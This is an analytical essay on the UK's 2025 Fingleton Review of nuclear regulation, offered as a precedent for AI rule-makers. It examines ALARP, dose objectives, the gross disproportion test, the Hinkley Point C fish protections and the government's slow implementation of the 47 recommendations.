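# The 2025 Fingleton Review of UK nuclear regulation as a precedent for AI rules

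## What the taskforce was asked to do and what it concluded

The Fingleton Review is an independent report on how the United Kingdom regulates its nuclear power stations, its nuclear submarines and the sites that serve them. A taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton delivered it to the Prime Minister in November 2025 as the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. The taskforce concluded that the rules had become slow, costly and out of proportion to the risks, and made 47 recommendations for changing them. Its brief did not cover AI, but the review is relevant to people who write rules for AI because they often look to older hazardous technologies for a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Mission critical* (2023), looked for lessons on AI safety in the regulation of other complex technologies. The chief executive of the AI company Faculty, writing in Verdict (*Faculty CEO makes a business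 case for nuance in regulating AI*), credited "extremely stringent regulation and inspection regimes" with preventing nuclear disasters. The review describes what one such regime costs after sixty years, and was written for a government that wants more reactors.

### From announcement to report

Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, announced the taskforce on 6 February 2025. The UK government had not yet appointed anyone to investigate, but in the press release, *Government rips up rules to fire-up nuclear power*, it already blamed regulation for the collapse of investment in the industry. It also blamed unnecessary rules for years of delay at Hinkley Point C, the only station then under construction, and pointed to a 30,000-page environmental assessment.

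Fingleton was appointed to lead the taskforce on 10 April 2025. He had run the Office of Fair Trading, Britain's former competition and consumer authority, and ministers presented his experience "from outside the nuclear industry" as an advantage. Four specialists joined him in late May, a few days after the first call for evidence had closed. The taskforce published an interim report on 11 August, took answers to 18 further questions until 8 September, and published its final report on 24 November. The government has since accepted all 47 recommendations (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel*, 2026).

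The specialists knew the industry well. Mark Bassett had spent over two decades at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's main nuclear safety regulator, and eight years at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Andrew Sherry, a professor of materials at Manchester, had been chief scientist of the National Nuclear Laboratory and had chaired the committee that advises the Defence Secretary on nuclear safety. The taskforce describes Sue Ion, an engineer with a 45-year career, as "a strong advocate for nuclear power". Mustafa Latif-Aramesh is a planning lawyer who has advised on more than 25 major infrastructure projects and many small reactor developments. None of the five biographies lists a post at an environmental regulator or a conservation body, although two chapters of the review cover environmental assessment and planning. The taskforce did consult the Environment Agency,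 Natural England and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds.

The Nuclear Industry Association told its members in *Government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce launches call for evidence* that it had convened its own taskforce the year before, whose recommendations had "played a part" in creating the official one.

### Remit and premises

The taskforce's remit covered civil and defence nuclear programmes, and safety, environmental and planning rules. It excluded nuclear security (protection against theft and sabotage), safeguards (checks that civil material stays out of weapons), fusion, and environmental protection in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The taskforce proposed a single Commission for Nuclear Regulation whose authority would also cover security and safeguards, although it had not reviewed either.

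The taskforce took the government's commitment to new reactors and the nuclear deterrent as given, so it did not consider whether to build at all. Its review discusses the benefits of nuclear power mainly so that readers can judge whether a rule is proportionate. The taskforce also assumed that reform must not weaken safety. It expected safety to improve, because simpler rules would free people to concentrate on the dangers that matter. That is plausible, but nobody can check it until the reforms have run for some years.

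### How Britain regulates nuclear safety

Under rules-based regulation, the regulator writes down exactly what an operator must do to control a hazard, so everybody knows in advance what counts as compliance. Alternatively, the regulator can set the outcome and let the operator choose and justify a method. Britain, Canada and Finland mostly take this second approach, which adapts more easily to new technology because nobody has to rewrite the rules for each new design. But it gives inspectors discretion, so an operator cannot be certain that its argument is good enough until an inspector accepts it. The United States has traditionally relied on detailed rules, though its regulator is moving towards goals for advanced reactors. Fingleton notes that no large nuclear country uses one approach alone.

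Goal-based regulation puts responsibility on the dutyholder, the organisation legally answerable for the hazard. For a power station, this is the company with the site licence. Inspectors can question the dutyholder, order it to stop work or prosecute it, but the dutyholder still decides how to keep the plant safe.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires dutyholders to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which practitioners usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. For example, according to the Health and Safety Executive's guidance for inspectors, *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously out of proportion, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously worthwhile, so the dutyholder must do it.

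Most real cases fall between the two, and there the law favours safety. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner is excused only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them. A measure fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis if it costs more than it is worth, but under ALARP a dutyholder may still have to adopt it. The larger the risk, the more the cost must exceed the benefit before the dutyholder may refuse.

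Inspectors have no formula for this and settle most cases by comparing the dutyholder's precautions with relevant good practice, the standards regulators already accept as satisfying the law. The Health and Safety Executive warns its staff against common mistakes, including the beliefs that ALARP obliges regulators to raise standards continually and entitles them to insist on every possible control. Much of the taskforce's complaint about nuclear practice is that people have made both mistakes.

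The dutyholder sets out its reasoning in a safety case, which argues, with evidence, that it understands the hazards and has reduced the risks to ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the term both for all the documents that together demonstrate high standards of safety and for any part of them that the dutyholder submits. A company writes a safety case before it builds, starts, substantially modifies or dismantles a plant, and usually reviews it every ten years. In principle, the safety case is primarily meant to help the people who run the plant, and the ONR inspectors who assess it are not its audience. The taskforce found that safety cases had grown into documents for winning approval, and it wants to restore that principle.

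A company that wants to build a large nuclear power station in England needs several approvals from different bodies:

| Approval | Who decides | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory justification | The Environment Secretary | Do the benefits of this type of reactor outweigh the harm its radiation may do to health? |
| Development consent | The relevant Secretary of State, after the Planning Inspectorate has examined the application | May the station go on this site, given its effects on people, landscape and wildlife? |
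| Environmental permits | The Environment Agency | What may the station discharge, and how must it handle waste and cooling water? |
| Nuclear site licence | ONR | Is the company competent to build and run the plant, and can it meet 36 standard conditions? |

Reactor vendors can also ask ONR and the environmental regulators to assess a design before anyone has chosen a site. This Generic Design Assessment is voluntary and can take up to four years. Wildlife law also requires ministers to take advice on protected habitats from Natural England, the government's conservation adviser. On military sites, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, a small team inside the Ministry of Defence with no statutory powers, does much of the work that ONR does on civil sites. Any of these bodies can hold up a whole project by refusing or by taking a long time to respond.

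### Three drivers and five problems

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported in its interim findings that respondents to its first call for evidence praised the expertise and independence of British regulators and said that buyers abroad treat their approval as a mark of quality. The complaint was about how the system uses that expertise. The taskforce did not find that the industry was dangerous or the regulator incompetent.

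In his opening letter to the Prime Minister, Fingleton attributes high cost and delay to three causes, which he believes also apply in other sectors. The system "punishes failure but cannot reward success", so it encourages risk aversion. An inspector who approves a design that later fails will have to answer for it, but nobody is likely to notice when an inspector sensibly decides not to demand another backup pump. Politicians make this worse when they will not say how much risk they will accept, or when they change their minds.

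The next driver he identifies is that people put process before outcome. They use elaborate procedures to protect themselves. If a project is late, overpriced or no better for the environment, everyone involved can show that they followed the steps. They use their judgement less because doing so carries a personal risk that following the procedure does not.

The last is incentives, since neither regulators nor operators gain from doing what would be best for the public overall. Regulators often don't count the indirect costs of delay, according to the taskforce's interim report, and operators with little competition have little reason to push for a cheaper solution.

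In the summary of the review the taskforce describes the failure again, this time as five problems:

1. Oversight is fragmented. As many as six regulators may deal with a single defence project, and none of them has the lead.
2. Regulators frequently make decisions that are more cautious and more expensive than the risk justifies.
3. Legislation puts process before outcomes, so that even a small change to an environmental permit can set off a long reassessment.
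4. Government departments are slow and indecisive, both when they make policy and when they act as regulators themselves. Ministerial approvals often have no clear time limit.
5. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has little financial reason to cut costs or to contest a disproportionate demand.

The two lists do not match exactly. Fragmentation, for example, has more to do with history than with anyone's incentives, since specialists in separate fields wrote most of the rules years apart, with little thought for how they would fit together. Caution and weak incentives are more closely linked. A dutyholder that expects a demanding inspector adds precautions and pages to its safety case in the hope of passing first time. If the inspector still asks for more, the dutyholder usually complies, because arguing would take time and might damage its reputation for safety. The inspector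 therefore has little chance to learn that the demand was excessive.

This is why Fingleton calls the failure systemic and spreads the blame over lawmakers, regulators and dutyholders. An inspector who eased requirements alone would bear the risk, and a company that objected by itself would pay for the delay. The difficulty of changing alone is also the argument for a "radical reset" over a series of small repairs. It is the most persuasive part of the diagnosis because it explains, without assuming that anyone acted badly, why competent people would keep producing results that few of them like.

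The taskforce's claim about how much regulation matters is less well supported. In August it wrote that some countries build for roughly half the British cost and that better regulation "may" explain a substantial part of the difference. By November it called regulation "central" to Britain's relative decline. Yet in its history chapter, it attributes the loss of Britain's early lead, from the 1970s onwards, to technical problems with reactor designs, changing political priorities and North Sea oil and gas. The two explanations could be true of different periods, but the taskforce does not distinguish between them.

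### Checking the evidence

These claims are hard to test because, as Fingleton states, the main text does not directly reference consultation responses or the supporting evidence for case studies. He cites the complicated form of the responses, the privacy of respondents and the wish to let people speak openly. These are decent reasons. An engineer who will face the same inspector next month is unlikely to say on the record that the inspector's demand was absurd.

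The review leaves out details that readers need to judge some of its evidence. One dutyholder told the taskforce that it had passed over modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked. The story fits the taskforce's diagnosis, but the review names neither the company nor the project, so outsiders can't find out how much the company's other worries influenced the decision. Fingleton also writes of "numerous instances" of measures far beyond what ALARP requires, but doesn't say how many decisions the taskforce looked at or how many of them were about right. The bibliography has more than 100 entries, which help with law, policy and published figures but don't show how common the excesses are.

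The taskforce received over 100 responses to its first call, which it described as a mixture of "evidence, opinions and lived experiences". About 30% each came from wider civil society and from industry, mostly civil. Some respondents have published their submissions, including ONR in *ONR's Response* (2025). The law firm Burges Salmon says in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* that the proportionality test in Recommendation 8 is substantively identical to one it had proposed, so readers can trace that idea from a submission to the review. By contrast, Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against the planned Suffolk station, argued in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that nuclear regulation "generally succeeds in being proportionate". The review does not reference the responses, so readers cannot trace how the taskforce weighed this objection against the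 complaints from industry.

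## How safety requirements grew beyond the risk

The taskforce's main technical complaint is that the requirement to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) has come to tighten safety measures without ever loosening them. Fingleton writes that dutyholders and regulators have focused on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable", so they keep reducing risks even where the gain is negligible. He blames very low numerical targets, rigid use of good practice, confusion about how much cost is too much, and operators who would rather comply than argue.

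### Numerical targets

In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk was tolerable. The Executive responded by sorting risks into three regions, and later extended the scheme to all industries. An unacceptable risk is too high even if nobody can practicably reduce it. People may run a tolerable risk once the dutyholder has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A broadly acceptable risk is so low that regulators will not press for further reductions, although the legal duty still applies.

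ONR sets numerical boundaries between these regions. Its Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases, contain nine targets covering normal operation, faults and accidents. Each target has a Basic Safety Level (BSL) at the top of the tolerable region and a Basic Safety Objective (BSO) at the bottom. If a plant exceeds a BSL, ONR considers shutting it down. Inspectors stop asking for improvements once a plant meets the BSO, but the dutyholder must still make any further improvements that are reasonably practicable.

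The BSO that the taskforce attacks most directly is the one for people living near a plant in normal operation. ONR derives it from two figures. The Health and Safety Executive regards a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable, and radiation specialists estimate that each sievert, the unit of radiation dose, adds 5% to a person's risk of dying of cancer. Dividing the first by the second gives the dose:

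0.000001 per year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts (mSv), a year

Fingleton sets this against other doses:

| Dose | mSv |
|---|---|
| ONR's objective for the public | 0.02 a year |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 |
| Recommended planning ceiling for a single source | 0.3 a year |
| Legal limit for the public | 1 a year |
| Average UK exposure, almost all natural or medical | 2.7 a year |
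| Average exposure in Cornwall, where there is more radon gas | 8.3 a year |

The average person therefore receives 135 times the objective. Fingleton calls the objective overly conservative, and ministers agreed in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's response to the review. But the comparison with average exposure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the objective covers only what a nuclear site adds, and nobody imposes Cornwall's radon on its residents. At 5% per sievert, the average dose of 2.7 mSv carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,400, more than the law allows a nuclear site to impose on its neighbours.

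A better comparison is with Canada and Japan, where operators typically plan for public doses of 0.1 to 0.3 mSv a year, 5 to 15 times Britain's Basic Safety Objective. The figures are not directly comparable, though, because operators work to reduce doses below a planning ceiling, while the British objective is the level below which inspectors stop seeking further reductions.

The 5% estimate depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation carries some risk and that half the dose carries half the risk. Nobody can observe an effect as small as one death in a million, so specialists extrapolate from higher doses. Some critics say this overstates the danger and that radiation does no harm below a certain threshold. A recent US executive order signalled that the American regulator would move away from the model. The International Commission on Radiological Protection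 and the British authorities still regard it as the best tool available, although the Commission acknowledges that it is uncertain at low doses and warns against adding up tiny doses to predict deaths.

The campaign groups in the ONR-NGO Forum draw the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. Their submission, which Stop Sizewell C published, supports keeping limits on how many people live near reactors, partly to guard against effects of low-level radiation that scientists do not yet fully understand.

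The government has ruled out revising the linear no-threshold model. If the one-in-a-million benchmark also stands, the objective works out at 0.02 mSv. A higher objective means accepting a higher estimated risk. That may be a sensible choice, but ministers should say openly that they are making it. ONR (2026) has proposed raising the objective to 0.1 mSv, which by the same arithmetic implies a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000. It based the proposal on likely doses around sites, the accuracy of measurement and the performance of existing and modern plants, and cited no new estimate of the risk.

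Regulators also tightened the dose targets without a new estimate of the risk. Fingleton reports that the 2006 edition of the principles lowered the targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, and ONR itself says the cuts were "not prompted by reviews of risk estimates". This is the chapter's clearest evidence of a ratchet, because operators kept doses lower than required and the regulator then made that performance the benchmark for the next plant. It may not explain the 0.02 mSv figure, though, since a number calculated from a fixed level of risk would not change with the industry's doses.

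Defenders of the objectives reply that the objectives are not binding. ONR describes six of the nine targets as akin to reference levels and says that they are not legal dose limits. Fingleton answers that inspectors and companies aim for the objectives anyway, because ONR also says they reflect modern standards and expectations. ONR seems to have accepted this criticism, since its 2026 draft renames the objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels" and states that they are not targets for dutyholders.

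Under Recommendation 6, the government would define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, because how much risk to accept in return for electricity or a deterrent is a political judgement. It would also direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. This would largely close the gap between the level of risk at which inspectors stop seeking further reductions and the level at which the dutyholder may stop making them. The taskforce considered setting a fixed dose that would automatically count as ALARP, but decided that a presumption was enough. Under Recommendation 7, ONR and the Environment Agency would bring their numerical targets into line with the government's definition and with international levels.

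### When good practice becomes compulsory

Relevant good practice, the usual yardstick for ALARP, is meant to leave companies a choice. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors, defines "good" as good enough to satisfy the law and says that inspectors should not normally ask for best practice. Good practice has no legal basis, and a company may choose another method. But in the same guide ONR says that it does not usually accept less protection than current good practice provides, and it counts its own Safety Assessment Principles as good practice. A company would therefore be sensible to treat the principles as requirements. Some people in the industry already call them "regulatory good practice", a mistake that Fingleton considers significant.

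The standard rises when the designers of a new plant add precautions, because their safety case becomes evidence of what is practicable and the next designer has to match it, even if nobody has discovered a new danger. Some of this rise is proper. ONR expects good practice to change as people learn more about hazards and technology improves, and there is no reason to fit an old pump if a safer one costs the same. The taskforce's complaint holds only where the extra protection costs more than it is worth.

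Fingleton's main example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi GE submitted for Generic Design Assessment. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is standard in boiling-water reactors, and the company argued from experience abroad that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Some ONR inspectors disagreed. They cited a 30 cm limit on lifts at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor, as good practice. The alternatives they raised included double lifting systems, major changes to the building and a 230-metre ramp that would have meant redesigning the whole site. Some of these would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after a delay and a cost that Fingleton calls significant but does not quantify.

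In this case inspectors applied a rule from one design to another where it didn't fit. Applying established principles can also reveal real faults. *Nuclear regulations in transition* (Bishop, 2025) describes a design that was not accepted because a less critical control system could alter the behaviour of a more critical one. Bishop, a safety engineer with more than 30 years' experience of such systems, thinks the taskforce made some valid points but that judging proportionality "is not an easy job". He suggests that regulators and companies agree ground rules away from the pressure of a live project.

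During the same assessment, the reactor's designers added high-efficiency air filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel-handling area. Fingleton puts the benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the limit for the public, that is 0.0001 mSv a year, or 0.5% of ONR's objective. Even under the linear no-threshold model, it would lower a person's yearly risk of death by only 1 in 200 million. So the model can't explain why the designers added the filters, because anyone who had used it to weigh the benefit would have seen how small it was. Fingleton calls the change expensive but gives no price. He also doesn't say whether his figure includes releases after an accident, which filters in a fuel-handling area might catch.

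Recommendation 7 is meant to fix this problem too. It would make dutyholders responsible for identifying good practice, including from other dangerous industries such as aviation and oil, and would make ONR's principles guidance for inspectors again. A company with enough expertise could use that freedom. But Fingleton admits that many companies rely on the regulator's guidance because they lack the staff to work out an alternative, and a change of wording will do little for them.

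### How much cost is too much

Parliament has never defined how far a cost must exceed the benefit to be grossly disproportionate. According to Fingleton, practitioners use a factor of 10 for a plant at the Basic Safety Level (BSL) and a factor of 1 for a plant at the Basic Safety Objective (BSO).

Suppose an extra cooling system costs £3 million and would prevent harm worth £1 million. If the plant is at the BSL, the owner may refuse only when the cost exceeds £10 million, so it must install the system. If the plant is at the BSO, the limit is £1 million, so the owner may refuse. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the owner refuse in both cases.

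In early cases, judges asked whether the time, trouble and expense of a safety measure were disproportionate to the risk, but some later judges required the disproportion to be gross. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, cites the 2011 Supreme Court case *Quantum v Baker*, in which Lord Mance called the stricter test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. ONR still tells its inspectors that gross disproportion is the usual test.

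Recommendation 8 would replace it. New regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act would ask whether a measure is proportionate, taking account of six factors:

1. the nature of the hazard;
2. how likely it is to occur;
3. how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect;
4. the cost, time and difficulty of the measure;
5. any relevant guidance from ministers or the regulator;
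6. whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, wholly or in part.

The government has promised only to define gross disproportion in law, which is a smaller change than abandoning it.

The taskforce's examples are a weak argument for Recommendation 8. At the Basic Safety Objective, the disproportion factor is 1, so the gross disproportion test adds nothing to an ordinary cost-benefit test and cannot explain why companies spend heavily on very small risks. Fingleton describes the alternatives to the fuel pool as grossly disproportionate, so they failed the existing test. The inspectors and designers in these cases needed to apply existing law. Replacing the test would make the most difference to plants near the Basic Safety Level, where people face the greatest risk and there is most reason to demand a margin for error.

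The list gives no method for weighing the factors. The fifth would make regulators' guidance part of the legal test, even though the taskforce considers that guidance too demanding. The sixth would let the value of an activity count against a precaution, while ALARP at present does not explicitly include wider benefits to society. Because the Act covers every employer, Nail expects the recommendation to have important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. The groups in the ONR-NGO Forum had already warned that the taskforce was using "more proportionate" as a euphemism for "more lenient", which is a fair criticism of the sixth factor.

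### Why operators rarely object

Companies often pay for excessive safety measures instead of objecting, to save time and protect their reputation. Fingleton adds that inspectors too often reject a proposal as not good enough without saying what would be. Companies then have to guess what will be accepted, and both they and their suppliers guess cautiously. Companies also lack the figures to challenge a demand, because they often calculate how much a measure would reduce the risk but seldom compare that with its cost.

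The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on a new facility by arguing for more proportionate earthquake protection. This suggests that regulators will accept a good case when somebody makes it.

ONR has published procedures for challenging its decisions, and the campaign groups take the rarity of challenges as a sign that the decisions are sound. They do not believe that EDF or the Ministry of Defence is too timid to argue. They also cite ONR's 2024 stakeholder survey, in which 72% of respondents said that ONR was proportionate and 9% disagreed. Among respondents at new-build sites, 75% agreed and nobody disagreed.

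The survey is better evidence than the taskforce's anecdotes in one respect, because it reports how many people were asked. But it measured opinions of ONR in general, and a respondent can think the regulator reasonable overall and still have paid for a pointless filter. ONR's evidence also supports the taskforce. In *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, Grant (2025) acknowledged on ONR's behalf that dutyholders don't often challenge it, and that an independent review of its culture had found that it tended towards perfectionism and risk aversion.

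Paul Fyfe, a director at ONR, repeated the admission in the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), but said he saw nothing in the taskforce's work that called for lower standards. Lizzi Collinge, the MP whose constituency includes the Heysham reactors, told him that ONR seemed "risk-averse to the point of silliness" in requiring them to withstand a one-in-10,000-year earthquake. Fyfe replied that ONR follows international good practice. They disagreed about the standard itself, so greater confidence among operators would not settle the dispute.

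Under Recommendation 5, dutyholders and regulators would reduce the paperwork that caution produces by shortening safety cases, removing duplication and writing them for the people who run the plant. In the defence sector, where successive teams re-examine the same technical detail, the first team would do most of the technical review and the others would concentrate on high-risk areas and management. Mustafa Latif-Aramesh, the taskforce's planning lawyer, told the committee that "complexity is not safety", because nobody can use reams of pages in an emergency. ONR has since revised its guidance on safety cases, but companies still have to be willing to defend shorter ones. ONR's chief inspector, Mike Finnerty, told S&P Global that the recommendation also needs a change of mindset.

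### Fish at Hinkley Point C

The taskforce found the same pattern outside radiation safety. Hinkley Point C will draw cooling water from the sea, and its fish protections will cost £700 million to design and install: £500 million for intakes that draw water in slowly, £150 million for a system that returns fish to the sea, and £50 million for an acoustic deterrent. EDF, the developer, estimated that each year these would save 528 twaite shad, 18 allis shad, 6 river lamprey, 0.083 salmon (one every 12 years) and 0.028 sea trout. More recent estimates put the twaite shad figure below 100.

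Over an assumed 60 years of operation, the cost is roughly £21,000 for each fish saved, or about £94,000 on the lower estimate for shad. These figures leave out running costs and any species that Fingleton does not list. He asks readers to blame the system rather than EDF or the regulators, and the law explains much of the result. Under the Habitats Regulations, which protect important wildlife sites, a developer must show beyond reasonable scientific doubt that a project will not harm a site. One court treated the loss of 0.54% of a habitat as an adverse effect. ALARP, by contrast, allows a company to argue that a measure costs too much.

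According to the ONR-NGO Forum, EDF originally agreed to the acoustic deterrent, then appealed against the requirement, lost, and began a judicial review that never reached a hearing. The campaigners cite this as proof that developers will fight regulators when they want to. It is a good counterexample to the taskforce's portrayal of operators as timid, although the deterrent was the cheapest of the three systems.

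The taskforce would let developers pay a fixed sum into a nature fund instead of assessing and offsetting each effect on the site. Fingleton compares the Hinkley spending with a £100,000 project that removed a weir from the River Monnow and reopened 160 kilometres of habitat, after which salmon returned upstream. Some conservation groups told the taskforce that nobody can put a price on a species, and others said that costs rise because developers plan too little for mitigation. The groups in the ONR-NGO Forum object to offsetting itself, though they were replying to the interim report and so did not address the fish counts. They cite a 2025 paper in *Nature Reviews Biodiversity* that describes offsetting's effectiveness as "generally poor", and argue that a habitat depends on local conditions that ecologists may not understand well enough to recreate. The Monnow project does not resolve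 their objection, because it helped salmon and nearly all the fish in EDF's estimate are shad.

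## What happened to the recommendations and who disputes them

The taskforce wanted to change who makes nuclear decisions and how inspectors and companies judge risk. Ministers accepted its proposals within days. A year later, regulators have revised some of their guidance and working arrangements, but Parliament has not created any of the proposed institutions. Critics doubt that the reforms will make nuclear power much cheaper, and some expect them to make it more dangerous.

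### Who would decide

Nobody has the authority to settle a disagreement between ONR and the Environment Agency, so a developer has to wait while they resolve it. The taskforce proposes a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, with five full-time members led by ONR's chief nuclear inspector. The existing regulators would keep their everyday work and refer novel or contentious decisions to the Commission. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), the Commission would hold the same powers as those regulators and give final approval to substantial decisions. It might also write guidance and decide planning appeals. Fingleton's models for the Commission include the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates.

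The UK government has promised to create the Commission, but describes it mainly as a way to resolve issues on which regulators cannot agree, a narrower role than the taskforce proposed. A body that only settled disagreements between regulators would not have heard the dispute over Hitachi GE's fuel pool, which was between a company and ONR. The taskforce's stronger version also has a weakness in such disputes, because a company that thought ONR too cautious would have to complain to a body led by ONR's own chief inspector.

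Until the Commission exists, ONR acts as lead regulator and is the single point of contact for projects that involve several bodies. In Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), ONR describes a group of six regulators, the "super six", that picks priority projects for joint work. The arrangement could start quickly because it needed no new law, but it gave ONR no power to overrule the other regulators.

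Ministers also plan to merge the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator into ONR, because some sites have to satisfy both, often for the same equipment. The taskforce wanted ONR to share the Environment Agency's powers over radioactive substances, so that only one regulator would oversee those substances on any site. Ministers have instead promised closer cooperation between ONR and the Environment Agency, and will reconsider the idea if that fails.

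The taskforce wanted ministers to use their existing powers to direct the regulators on tolerable risk. Ministers chose to ask an expert panel first, and they expect regulators to follow its advice "as appropriate". Ministers told the panel not to change the Health and Safety Executive's numerical boundaries, so it can change how the nuclear industry applies the one-in-a-million benchmark but not the benchmark itself.

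Ministers have also changed the taskforce's proposed nature payment, which would have required no site assessment. They prefer Environmental Delivery Plans, which Natural England draws up in advance for particular places or kinds of development. The developer pays once, and the payment replaces surveys and tailored mitigation only for the environmental features the plan covers. Someone still has to study the likely damage, but one study can cover many projects.

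| Reform | Government's target date | Legal change needed |
|---|---|---|
| ONR as lead regulator | March 2026 | None |
| Definition of tolerable risk | June 2026 | None, because ministers can already direct regulators |
| Legal definition of gross disproportion | End of 2026 | Regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act |
| Commission for Nuclear Regulation | Summer 2028 | Act of Parliament |
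| Merger of ONR and the defence regulator | End of 2028 | Changes to the Energy Act 2013 |
| Nature payments for civil projects | Opportunities identified by autumn 2026 | None for Environmental Delivery Plans; an Act for payment without assessment |

### From acceptance to delivery

The government accepted "the principle" of all 47 recommendations as soon as the review appeared. Two days later, on 26 November 2025, Starmer sent the industry a "strategic steer" that promised full implementation within two years, subject to the time needed for legislation, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *GOING NUCLEAR* (2026). The detailed plan followed in March 2026 and set a deadline of the end of 2027, but gave later dates for the Commission and the merger. The taskforce had wanted the Commission by the end of 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK nuclear regulatory reform*.

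Ministers could also accept a recommendation in principle and change its substance. The taskforce asked for legal deadlines on environmental permits, but ministers declined because an agency facing a deadline might reject a reasonable application that needed only a little more time. That objection is sensible, but few people who heard that the government had accepted all 47 recommendations would guess that it had rejected the main point of one. Ministers are also relying on Environmental Outcomes Reports, the planned replacement for environmental impact assessment, although Fingleton had called the new system "largely the same, or worse".

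Regulators have made most of the visible progress. In March, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, gave regulators and companies six months to explain how they would change their approach to risk. ONR replied that it had set up a forum for chief executives and was making its assessment of new reactor designs more flexible (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). The Environment Agency had put its nuclear staff under single leadership, but warned that it would need enough nuclear experts to carry out the reforms alongside its existing work. The regulators hope to cut the time for approving a design from three or four years to two, according to Bradstock's *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (2026).

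In a policy published on 30 September, ONR told inspectors that the concept of relevant good practice is not prescribed in law and that they may draw on standards from other industries. The first point is not new, and companies treated good practice as compulsory anyway. The policy will matter only if inspectors accept alternatives more readily than before.

ONR's revision of its Safety Assessment Principles could have a larger effect, because it includes the proposed increase in the public dose objective. The consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September, and the final version is due in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The government's definition of tolerable risk, which was supposed to guide the new figures, was late, so ONR consulted on them before ministers had said how much risk they would accept.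 If the definition ends up fitting the figures ONR has chosen, ONR will in practice have made the political judgement that the taskforce wanted to take away from it.

In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Decisions on risk definitions and on releasing sites were more than 90 days overdue. Bradstock later described the ten as "implemented", which is a stronger claim. The count is a rough measure because it gives a change in guidance the same weight as a new national Commission. The overdue decision on risk is more worrying because ministers could have made it without Parliament.

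Ministers do need Parliament for the largest changes. The government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026. In June an MP asked whether ministers would introduce it before the summer recess, and Michael Shanks, the energy minister, replied that it would come "when Parliamentary time allows" (Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Power*, 2026). Ministers had not published the bill's contents by late July, and appear not to have introduced it by early December. The Energy Independence Bill, which they introduced on 4 November, is a separate measure. Its long title, on UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) page, covers radioactive waste but does not mention a Commission or nuclear regulators.

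Starmer and Reeves have both left the posts they held when they made these promises. In September Fingleton warned the new government against "risk aversion" in Whitehall. He feared that officials believed Britain was still locked into the EU's environmental rules (nuclear-news, *Don't get 'locked in' by EU rules, top nuclear adviser warns Burnham*, 2026). The reforms have not yet changed the taskforce's best-known example, the acoustic fish deterrent at Hinkley Point C, which boats have spent the past year laying and testing (Carbonez, *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development*, 2026).

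### How much of the cost comes from regulation

Fingleton called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and ministers repeated the claim when they announced the bill. University of Sussex researchers Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the case for deregulation rests on assumption instead of evidence. They have a point about how large the effect of deregulation would be.

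The government's forecast is modest. In the March plan, ministers said that better coordination, repeated designs and more proportionate permits could save "hundreds of millions of pounds" in overruns at Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C. The taskforce says some countries build nuclear stations for roughly half the British cost. Matching them would save about £10 billion on a £20 billion station, while a saving of £500 million would be 2.5% of the cost.

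The costs the taskforce documented at Hinkley are similar in size. The fish protections come to £700 million, and a plant to remove naturally occurring metals from groundwater added about £60 million. Together they would be less than 4% of the cost of a £20 billion station, and Hinkley will cost more than £20 billion.

Supporters of the review can fairly reply that these sums understate the problem. Hinkley is half built and Sizewell C copies its design, so reform comes too late to change most of their cost. Excessive caution may also add a little to the price of thousands of valves, cables and documents, and nobody would list those increases as regulatory costs. The larger savings could come from later fleets of small reactors. The government expects reform to improve "delivery certainty" for those reactors, but gives no figure for the improvement.

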